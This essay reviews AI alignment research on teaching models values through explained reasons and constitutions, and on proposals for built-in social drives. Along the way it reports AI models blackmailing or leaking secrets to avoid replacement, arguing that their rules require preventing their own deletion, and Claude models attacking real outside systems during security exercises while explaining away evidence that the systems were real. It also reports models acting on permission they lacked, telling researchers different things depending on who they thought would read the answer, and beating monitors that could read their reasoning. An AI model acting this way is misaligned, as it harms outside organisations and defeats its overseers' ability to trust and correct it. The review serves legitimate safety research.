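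In the last set, the person asking for advice faces the dilemma, not the AI. For example, a security specialist at a power grid asks whether to let automatic defences act more often without human approval. Claude discusses an earlier accident and ways to speed up approval, but leaves the decision to the people responsible. This is quite unlike an AI agent discovering it is about to be shut down, yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader check for bad behaviour.

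Training on advice about this subject did little unless Claude had first rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fiction about AIs behaving well, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was higher because these models had received only light chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described an AI getting through a difficult conversation.

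The benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This was a mild test, because the researchers chose tasks that rewarded the same harmless behaviour the documents encouraged. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

### Explained values and bare rules

If reasons affect how a model generalises, then two models that learn the same behaviour for different reasons should act differently in new situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American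 things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

As in the experiment with AI dispatchers, what the models had read beforehand determined what they learned from the same examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the documents had to present a behaviour as a consequence of a value. Mentioning the two together wasn't enough, just as pairing alone had failed with the children in the Squarefaces experiment.

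Li and colleagues then studied a more serious problem, AI agents that do harm to avoid being replaced. They wrote a specification, a document like Claude's constitution, that explained why a fear of being replaced can distort an AI's judgment. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the specification and then on short conversations that followed it. In the tests, each model worked as a company's e-mail agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking secrets. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on only the documents or only the conversations left the rates much higher.

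The tests differed in form from the conversations, but the specification discussed the tests' central issue, self-preservation. The result is therefore a less impressive example of generalisation than the cheese result. According to The Decoder, the study left open whether the effect would survive reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons behind them, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the one with reasons. Both longer versions led to better behaviour than the rules alone, so part of the advantage of explaining values may come from giving the model more guidance of any kind.

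Reasons were especially useful for preventing a model from twisting its rules. A model might argue that deleting it would be irreversible, that its rules forbid irreversible actions, and that it must therefore prevent its own deletion. With bare rules, one Qwen model argued this way 20% of the time. Subrules cut this to 12%, and reasons to 2%. The other model's rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. It is hard to write a rule that nobody can twist, but a model that has learned what a rule is for is less able to twist it.

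Several researchers worked on both of these studies, so a separate attempt at Google DeepMind is useful. A team there trained Gemini 3 Flash on single replies to people with difficult problems, then tested it in four very different settings. In one, it played a therapist whose client became steadily more deluded. Chat training improved behaviour in all four, and midtraining documents helped in most. But the team spent weeks getting the documents to work, and its early models could list the intended values before they reliably acted on them.

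The team also saw Gemini apply a value too broadly. They had tried to teach it to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was sensible, but there were so many that the model started asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?"

By contrast, OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AIs made little difference in realistic tests, even though they too explained why the AI had avoided the worse choice. Giving reasons, then, isn't always enough. OpenAI deliberately left out any safety training that would have shown the model how to act on those reasons, and Li and colleagues' models needed both the reasons and the training. But the missing training can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues' documents helped a model that had received only general chat training afterwards.

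### Reckless on real systems

By May 2026, Anthropic had used Kutasov and colleagues' methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in their tests. Some later models still failed badly in a situation nobody had tested. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The testers had asked each model to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

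In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real company's database. It repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic at first accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

Anthropic changed its mind after further experiments. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its steps. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model much more likely to mention that it might be, but the model continued about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement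 that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away anything that would have kept it from its task, and had been reckless about the harm it might do.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, realised that it was attacking a real company, but wrongly assumed it had permission because the company's name matched the one in the exercise. When researchers replayed the situation, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. When asked who had given permission, the model answered every time that it had none. So Opus 4.7 responded to being told it lacked permission, but rarely checked whether it had permission in the first place.

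The exercises also made it hard for the models to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault prevented it from quitting. An internal research model kept going after its target shut down. When researchers gave that model a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within a few steps.

Momentum also made Mythos 5 less likely to stop. It stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it just before a harmful step that other systems were off limits, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Milgram's volunteers also reached the maximum shock in small steps.

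Anthropic found no definite cause, but one of its suggestions closely resembles the problem with the hospital assistant. Models do much of their training in simulations, where entering an invented credit card number harms nobody. A model that learns "harm is acceptable in a simulation" will do as well in those simulations as one that learns not to invent the number. It may also learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure, since in training that is usually correct. Excuses of this kind appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes and became less common as training went on, so the training didn't obviously encourage them.

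Anthropic had also left some tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that it couldn't finish out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. The company now calls this a mistake. A version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. It seems, then, that a model can learn at least some of the restraint Mythos 5 lacked.

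The problem also occurred outside these four exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes another accidentally impossible test, in which a model went outside the test and tried to get into the institute's own systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the institute deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

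### What tests can show

Newer models do better in tests based on these incidents. In one simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because newer models realise they are being tested.

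This matters because a test can only measure what a model does given what it believes about its situation. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests but in only 10% of real tasks, its rate of misbehaviour will be

in tests: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

in real use: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%.

A second model that misbehaves 10% of the time, whether or not it believes it is being tested, would do much worse than the first in tests but be considerably safer in use. Training that made the first model better at spotting tests would raise its score without improving its values. OpenAI raises the possibility that training on documents about AI alignment might do this by teaching a model what alignment tests look like.

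Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. In the simulated exercises, the Claude models did severe harm only after concluding that something about the situation was fake, and they were right. Someone who shoots an enemy in a video game hasn't revealed much about how they treat people. Anthropic is therefore unsure how worrying the newer models' rates are. But Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion on the real internet, where it was wrong. A model that can't reliably tell simulated situations from real ones needs to be careful in both.

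Asking the model what it believes doesn't solve the problem. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. This modest difference suggests that what the model admitted depended partly on who it thought would see the answer. Its written reasoning was no more reliable. An automatic monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions during the incident when it could read that reasoning, but about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

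Real incidents avoid some of these problems because the outside systems were real, whatever the model believed. But there are few such incidents, and they are hardly a fair sample of ordinary use. They also don't show how people would have behaved in the same situations. Researchers could test that by telling professional security testers that a network was simulated, gradually planting more evidence that it was real, and counting how many stopped to check.

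### Distant strangers and unfamiliar minds

Children also learn values from a narrow set of examples. A girl learns not to hurt her brother, her classmates and the family dog. These lessons fit both the rule "don't hurt anyone who can suffer" and the rule "don't hurt anyone close to you". If she meets few outsiders, she may reach adulthood without having to choose between them.

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that most people fail to follow their own values when the victim is far away. Nearly everyone agrees that a man who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in and save the child, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer saw no moral difference between that child and one dying of hunger or disease abroad, whom the man could save at a similar cost. Critics reply that the cases differ because the need abroad never ends, many other people could help, and perhaps we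 owe more to those near us.

This disagreement shows why people and models are hard to compare. We can judge whether a model has generalised correctly by checking its behaviour against what its developer intended, but nobody designed human concern for others, so it has no intended scope. A fairer standard for people is whether they would still defend their behaviour once they understood the facts.

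By that standard, human values have sometimes clearly failed to carry over. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because anaesthetics were risky and partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain as older patients did. These doctors cared about pain but, like Opus 4.7, didn't see that their value applied to the case in front of them. Practice changed as evidence accumulated that newborns were suffering.

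Few things move people as reliably as a baby's cry, but the babies often received a drug that paralysed their muscles, so they couldn't cry or struggle. This left little to trigger the innate responses that might otherwise have helped them.

The cues that trigger sympathy can also mislead people. If Byrnes is right that innate circuits respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, people should sympathise easily with a cartoon seal, which feels nothing, and with difficulty with a fish on a hook, which has no voice and an expressionless face. The fish's nervous system and behaviour bear on whether it suffers, but its resemblance to a person is poor evidence either way. For most of human history, anything with a human face and voice was a human being, so little in people's experience separated caring about minds from caring about faces. The hospital assistant had the same trouble separating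 patients' consent from staff badges.

Still, innate sympathy can correct a bad theory once people see whom it harms. British abolitionists circulated a drawing of the slave ship *Brookes* with rows of bodies packed into its hold, which made the suffering harder to ignore. Many Americans reconsidered their views on homosexuality when their own child came out. In both cases, people had justifications ready, but they still felt sympathy, and that gave them a reason to think again.

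Mythos 5 might have benefited from something similar. Each time it encountered evidence that it was harming real people, it produced another argument for continuing, and nothing outside the argument made it hesitate. But such a feeling wouldn't guarantee restraint, since many of Milgram's volunteers were visibly distressed and still went on to the highest shock level. It would also give the least protection to victims who don't look or sound like people. In those cases humans have to rely on evidence and argument, which a model can learn from too.

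## Would built-in social drives make an AI's values more stable?

Nothing besides its own arguments made Mythos 5 hesitate. Several researchers think AI needs a separate source of hesitation, and they propose building in a counterpart to human instincts. Most of these proposals are untested.

### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants AI to have "maternal instincts". At a conference in August 2025, he predicted that smart AI agents would quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). He therefore thinks people shouldn't count on dominating them. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

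Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes Hinton as saying that most caring AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they won't want us to die. Like Byrnes's imaginary agent that wants to cure cancer, an AI that cares what happens to people has a reason to keep caring. But in October 2026, Hinton questioned whether a protective disposition would last in an AI that could modify its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

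The kind of mother the AI would be also matters. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's warning that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, simply to get things done. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the related worry that a caregiving AI might spoil us and make us passive. Good caregivers help a child become independent, but an instinct to keep people safe and happy wouldn't necessarily include that.

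Hinton said he didn't know how to build such an instinct, as Entrepreneur reported. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) has since tried to build one in a very small simulated world. The simulated people get thirsty, and a neural network can either bring them water or earn a reward by doing its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned and the network has to replace it first.

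Balogh decided in advance what counts as harm. Bringing someone clean water scores 1, missing the deadline for bringing it scores 0.2, and giving anyone poisoned water scores 0. A second network, the "mother", supervises the first until the first can score actions by these standards, including what each action makes possible later, and the supervision then ends.

A veto then protects the people. If any available action has a care score of at least 0.5, the network may choose only among such actions, however much reward the others offer. Balogh shows that multiplying reward by care would be a weaker protection. Suppose bringing water has a reward of 3 and a care score of 1, while the network's own task has a reward of 10 and a care score of 0.2. The products are 3 and 2, so the network brings the water. But if the task's reward rises to 20, its product becomes 4, and the network does the task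 instead.

Further learning could still weaken the network's ability to recognize harm, so Balogh added a check that rejects any update that would leave the network unable to make the required judgments. With these protections, the networks used no harmful words in 270 episodes of speaking to people and caused no avoidable harm across 486 episodes.

This is good evidence that a system can keep a value through further learning if its designer controls both the learning and the choice of actions. But Balogh supplied the definition of harm, and the water world had only 27 kinds of situation and action to judge. Nobody can list every way of harming a person in the real world. Balogh also has not shown in general whether a network would choose to keep its protections, which is the doubt Hinton raised.

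### Hard-wired objectives

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of something he had recommended for years. The Decoder reports that in LeCun's "objective-driven AI", a system could act only to achieve specified goals and within built-in guardrails. These would include broad ones, such as empathy and subservience to humans, and simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares the guardrails to the drives that evolution built into animals.

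Like Balogh's veto, these guardrails would act when the system chooses what to do, so they could hold even if the system learned different goals. But LeCun was describing a design, not an experimental result. The broad guardrails are also much harder to specify than the rule about knives. For example, an AI can't be subservient to humans in general when two humans want opposite things.

### A sense of vulnerability

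In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable reports that two University of Southern California researchers, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his former student Kingson Man, propose starting with the AI's own welfare. Developers would give an AI internal variables that represent its "health" or "integrity" and a drive to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it. Damasio has patented the idea, but Crable writes that such an AI may be some way off.

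Someone would still have to decide which actions upset the balance. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, try to derive concern for others from vulnerability itself. An agent that can suffer damage or die has a reason to keep its options open. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so the agent often benefits from keeping them healthy and able to act. Since it controls even its own body imperfectly, it may come to treat reliable partners almost as part of itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a way to study this with reinforcement learning, but they don't report an experiment.

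If an AI cares about people because it depends on them, its concern should last only as long as the dependence does. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect cooperation to benefit agents when they are "sufficiently interdependent", but an AI that could run its own power stations and factories might not need people. It would still have its drive to stay alive, which is one of the things Hinton fears.

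### Byrnes's social rewards

The most detailed discussion of the difficulties is Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He imagines that someone has worked out how the brain learns and built a powerful AI on the same principles. The AI learns continually from a reward function, the part of its code that determines what it finds rewarding. So far it is a "ruthless sociopath" that lies and cheats whenever this helps, and its makers ask Byrnes what reward function they should write instead.

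Byrnes would start from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and leave out the hostile drives that make people pick fights or enjoy an enemy's suffering. In his theory, one setting in the brain determines whether someone counts as a friend or an enemy, so programmers could permanently set it to "friend". The AI could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he isn't sure that spite can be left out entirely, because an AI that lacks a major human emotion may be worse at empathising with people who feel it.

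To install these rewards, programmers would probably find and label the AI's internal concepts of human emotions, so that the reward could depend on what the AI thinks people feel. They would add detectors for faces and voices, then have the AI watch videos of people and talk with them. They could also choose whose approval the AI wants, which parents can't do for their teenagers.

Byrnes wants an AI to have both rewards because either alone would be dangerous. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips. Approval Reward should add respect for people's wishes and pride in following norms. Nobody has built such an AI, and Byrnes has several worries about what would happen if someone did.

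### Which beings would count?

An AI's sympathy might not extend to people, leaving it as indifferent to them as people are to bacteria. Or its sympathy might extend too widely, and it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of humans.

Better detectors would solve only part of this problem, because an AI with the same reward as people would also have their motive to look away from suffering.

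Byrnes leans towards tuning the detectors to people but not animals. Most people want animals treated well, so an AI that respected their wishes would treat animals well too. But he adds that people want this "when it's costless", and good treatment of farm animals often costs money. An AI built this way could reproduce the human failure to generalise moral concern to animals, and make it harder to correct.

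### Good conduct without fear of being caught

People may follow norms partly because they might get caught breaking them. Byrnes is unusually scrupulous about honesty, and when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI could be sure that nobody would ever catch it. If it wanted admiration, it could even brainwash people into admiring it.

Byrnes presents this worry as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist says he fears being caught even in lies that wouldn't upset anyone, yet hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right. So he mainly wants to protect his picture of himself as honest. People can also care how they would look to a cartoon character without trying to brainwash the character.

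One man's introspection is weak evidence about people in general, let alone about AI. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a more general thought experiment. A supernatural being offers to give your spouse a bubble tea if you press a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever know. Byrnes thinks you would refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant, even if their suffering has no consequences for you.

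One reader replied that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness only to show that such motives are possible. A society can survive with 5% of its members like this because the other 95% can restrain them. Nobody could restrain a single AI more powerful than everyone else, so its makers would need to be very confident that it wasn't like the 5%.

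Byrnes concludes that good conduct can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the AI's pride develops in the right way. Suppose programmers make the AI want the approval of a man called Hugh. The actions he approves of will all make a good impression on him, even when they aren't honest. Because Hugh reacts to how the AI seems, seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty, and the AI will probably learn that instead.

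Byrnes would rather begin with something the AI enjoys for its own sake. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and then becomes proud of being one. Similarly, an AI that hated confusion and loved understanding might come to admire people who seek and share the truth, and take pride in doing so too. Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", and admits that it resembles him. He wants it to tell people what it thinks they should do about dangerous AI, even when they don't want to hear it. He expects this plan to fail, but prefers it to the alternatives, which seem even worse to him.

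### Whether results crowd out pride

An AI's desire for good results might also override its pride in good conduct. An AI that wanted to maximize pleasure in the world but also to respect society's norms could gradually change those norms until people welcomed being put on heroin drips. It might do this without ever breaking a rule or even intending the outcome.

Byrnes's optimist replies that an AI with enough foresight could notice that its actions were changing people's values and object. Human culture drifts partly because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single dominant AI could plan ahead. This is plausible, but it assumes that the AI would take pride in avoiding slow influence on people's values, as well as in avoiding lies and broken promises.

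The optimist also argues that Sympathy Reward, at some intermediate strength, should do some good without overwhelming the AI's other motives, because an extremely strong reward would make the AI sacrifice everything to pleasure and an extremely weak one would have no effect. But as the reward gets stronger, the AI's behaviour might change suddenly rather than gradually. Similarly, if a child sits on one end of a seesaw and sand is poured into a bucket on the other, the child's end stays down until the seesaw tips all the way over. Byrnes concedes that the argument has gaps and that nobody knows the right setting.

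### Two dilemmas

Byrnes sees two dilemmas for any plan of this kind. One concerns the signal used to teach an AI what is good. Suppose a care robot is rewarded whenever a detector classifies the old man it looks after as comfortable.

If the robot keeps learning from this signal, it will eventually find the detector's mistakes. Sedated people look very comfortable, so the robot may come to prefer sedating him. This is called specification gaming, and more learning tends to make it worse.

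The programmers could instead turn the signal off after a year, while the robot still associates comfort with warm blankets and good company. But its understanding of the world will keep growing. It may learn that painful exercises would spare the man worse pain later, or hear of a new treatment that removes pain along with most of a patient's memories. These cases fit its old idea of comfort in some ways but not in others, and it no longer has a signal to show which ways matter. A person could keep imagining the new case and noticing how it feels, but the robot might form a preference almost at random.

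Human compassion may avoid some of this trouble because the brain learns selectively. In Byrnes's theory, the brain updates its learned sense of "another person" only when someone is present, but keeps using it when nobody is. People therefore don't gradually learn to stop caring about absent friends. Byrnes once thought pausing some kinds of learning helped explain why people aren't ruthless. He now thinks pausing alone is more likely to produce phobias than kindness, and that the reward also has to depend on the right thing, such as a belief that the other person is happy.

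The other dilemma is whether to lock in particular values, such as the belief that torture is wrong. Without locked values, programmers can't predict what the AI will want after great changes in technology and in its own understanding. But locking values in prevents the AI from improving morally. A well-meaning programmer in 1770, for example, might have locked in respect for property, including the ownership of slaves. A locked value may also fail when the concepts it relies on change.

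Byrnes finds all these options intuitively unacceptable. If he had to choose, he would mostly let the signal keep updating and leave the values unlocked, because people already live this way. He would rely on the AI's foresight to protect the values it cares about, much as he avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start craving them. But an AI with bad values could use the same foresight to prevent anyone from correcting them. If the values stay unlocked, even the most detailed plan for giving AI human-like drives leaves its particular values free to change.

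### The case for learning values from culture

Human instincts may also be the wrong thing to copy. A reader of *Perils* argued that much of the morality AI needs comes from culture. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves without objecting, and few people today object to eating meat despite the suffering it causes. People arrived at impartial concern for everyone's suffering only recently, partly by reasoning, and some then came to feel it deeply. The reader would rather the world be ruled by a being with Claude Opus's morality than by a randomly chosen human.

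Byrnes's plan partly addresses this objection because it would remove spite. Favouritism is harder to remove, because Approval Reward makes some people's opinions matter more than others'. An AI that cared most about its developers' approval might do what they wanted at everyone else's expense.

Byrnes replied that even impartial concern draws on innate compassion. People have started movements for many causes, but never to ensure that trees have an even number of leaves. Innate compassion is a good explanation of why ideas about suffering appeal to humans, but that doesn't show that an AI would need the same instinct. A language model can learn from human writing that compassion has already shaped.

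Even if culture provides better values than instinct does, an AI won't necessarily keep them. The model that had learned from documents to assign crews fairly mostly stopped after a few contrary examples. The reader suggested taking moral ideas from culture and finding a way to make an AI "feel" them as people do. Most of the content would then come from culture, with something like an innate reward to motivate the AI.

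Byrnes's analysis concerns reinforcement-learning agents that resemble brains, and an essay in Asterisk points out that it has little bearing on AI safety if language models are enough to reach human-level AI. In his *6 reasons* post, Byrnes took no side on whether language models' human-like behaviour will last, but he was more pessimistic in his reply to the reader. He called today's models "basically fine" and credited this to their imitation of human writing. However, he expects a new kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitating people at all to replace them before superintelligence arrives. Even if that doesn't happen, he expects reinforcement learning to weaken human writing's influence on what models do, and competition to favour AIs that are more aggressive and more willing to bend rules.

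### What a built-in drive could keep stable

Building a drive into an AI doesn't make the drive permanent. Nobody can easily alter a person's hypothalamus, but an AI's reward function is code. Its developer can change it, and so could an AI able to modify itself. Byrnes thinks his plans would survive self-modification if they worked at all, though he says he hasn't considered this carefully.

A reward would also have no effect on a language model in ordinary use, because its weights are fixed. During further training, however, it might pull the model's values back after a bad influence, which nothing in current models does. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on insecure code while also rewarding one of them for considerate answers to other questions. If the reward works, the rewarded copy should end up less misaligned than the other, even on subjects the reward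 never covered.

Building in a drive could therefore make an AI's values somewhat more stable, but mostly it shifts the problem to specifying the drive. Balogh could protect a complete definition of harm because the world was tiny. In the real world, programmers could tie a drive to something simple, such as a human face. The drive would keep its meaning but leave out some beings that matter. Or they could tie it to a richer idea, such as wellbeing, which the AI would have to learn and might come to understand differently. The AI's values could then change even if the drive itself stayed unchanged.
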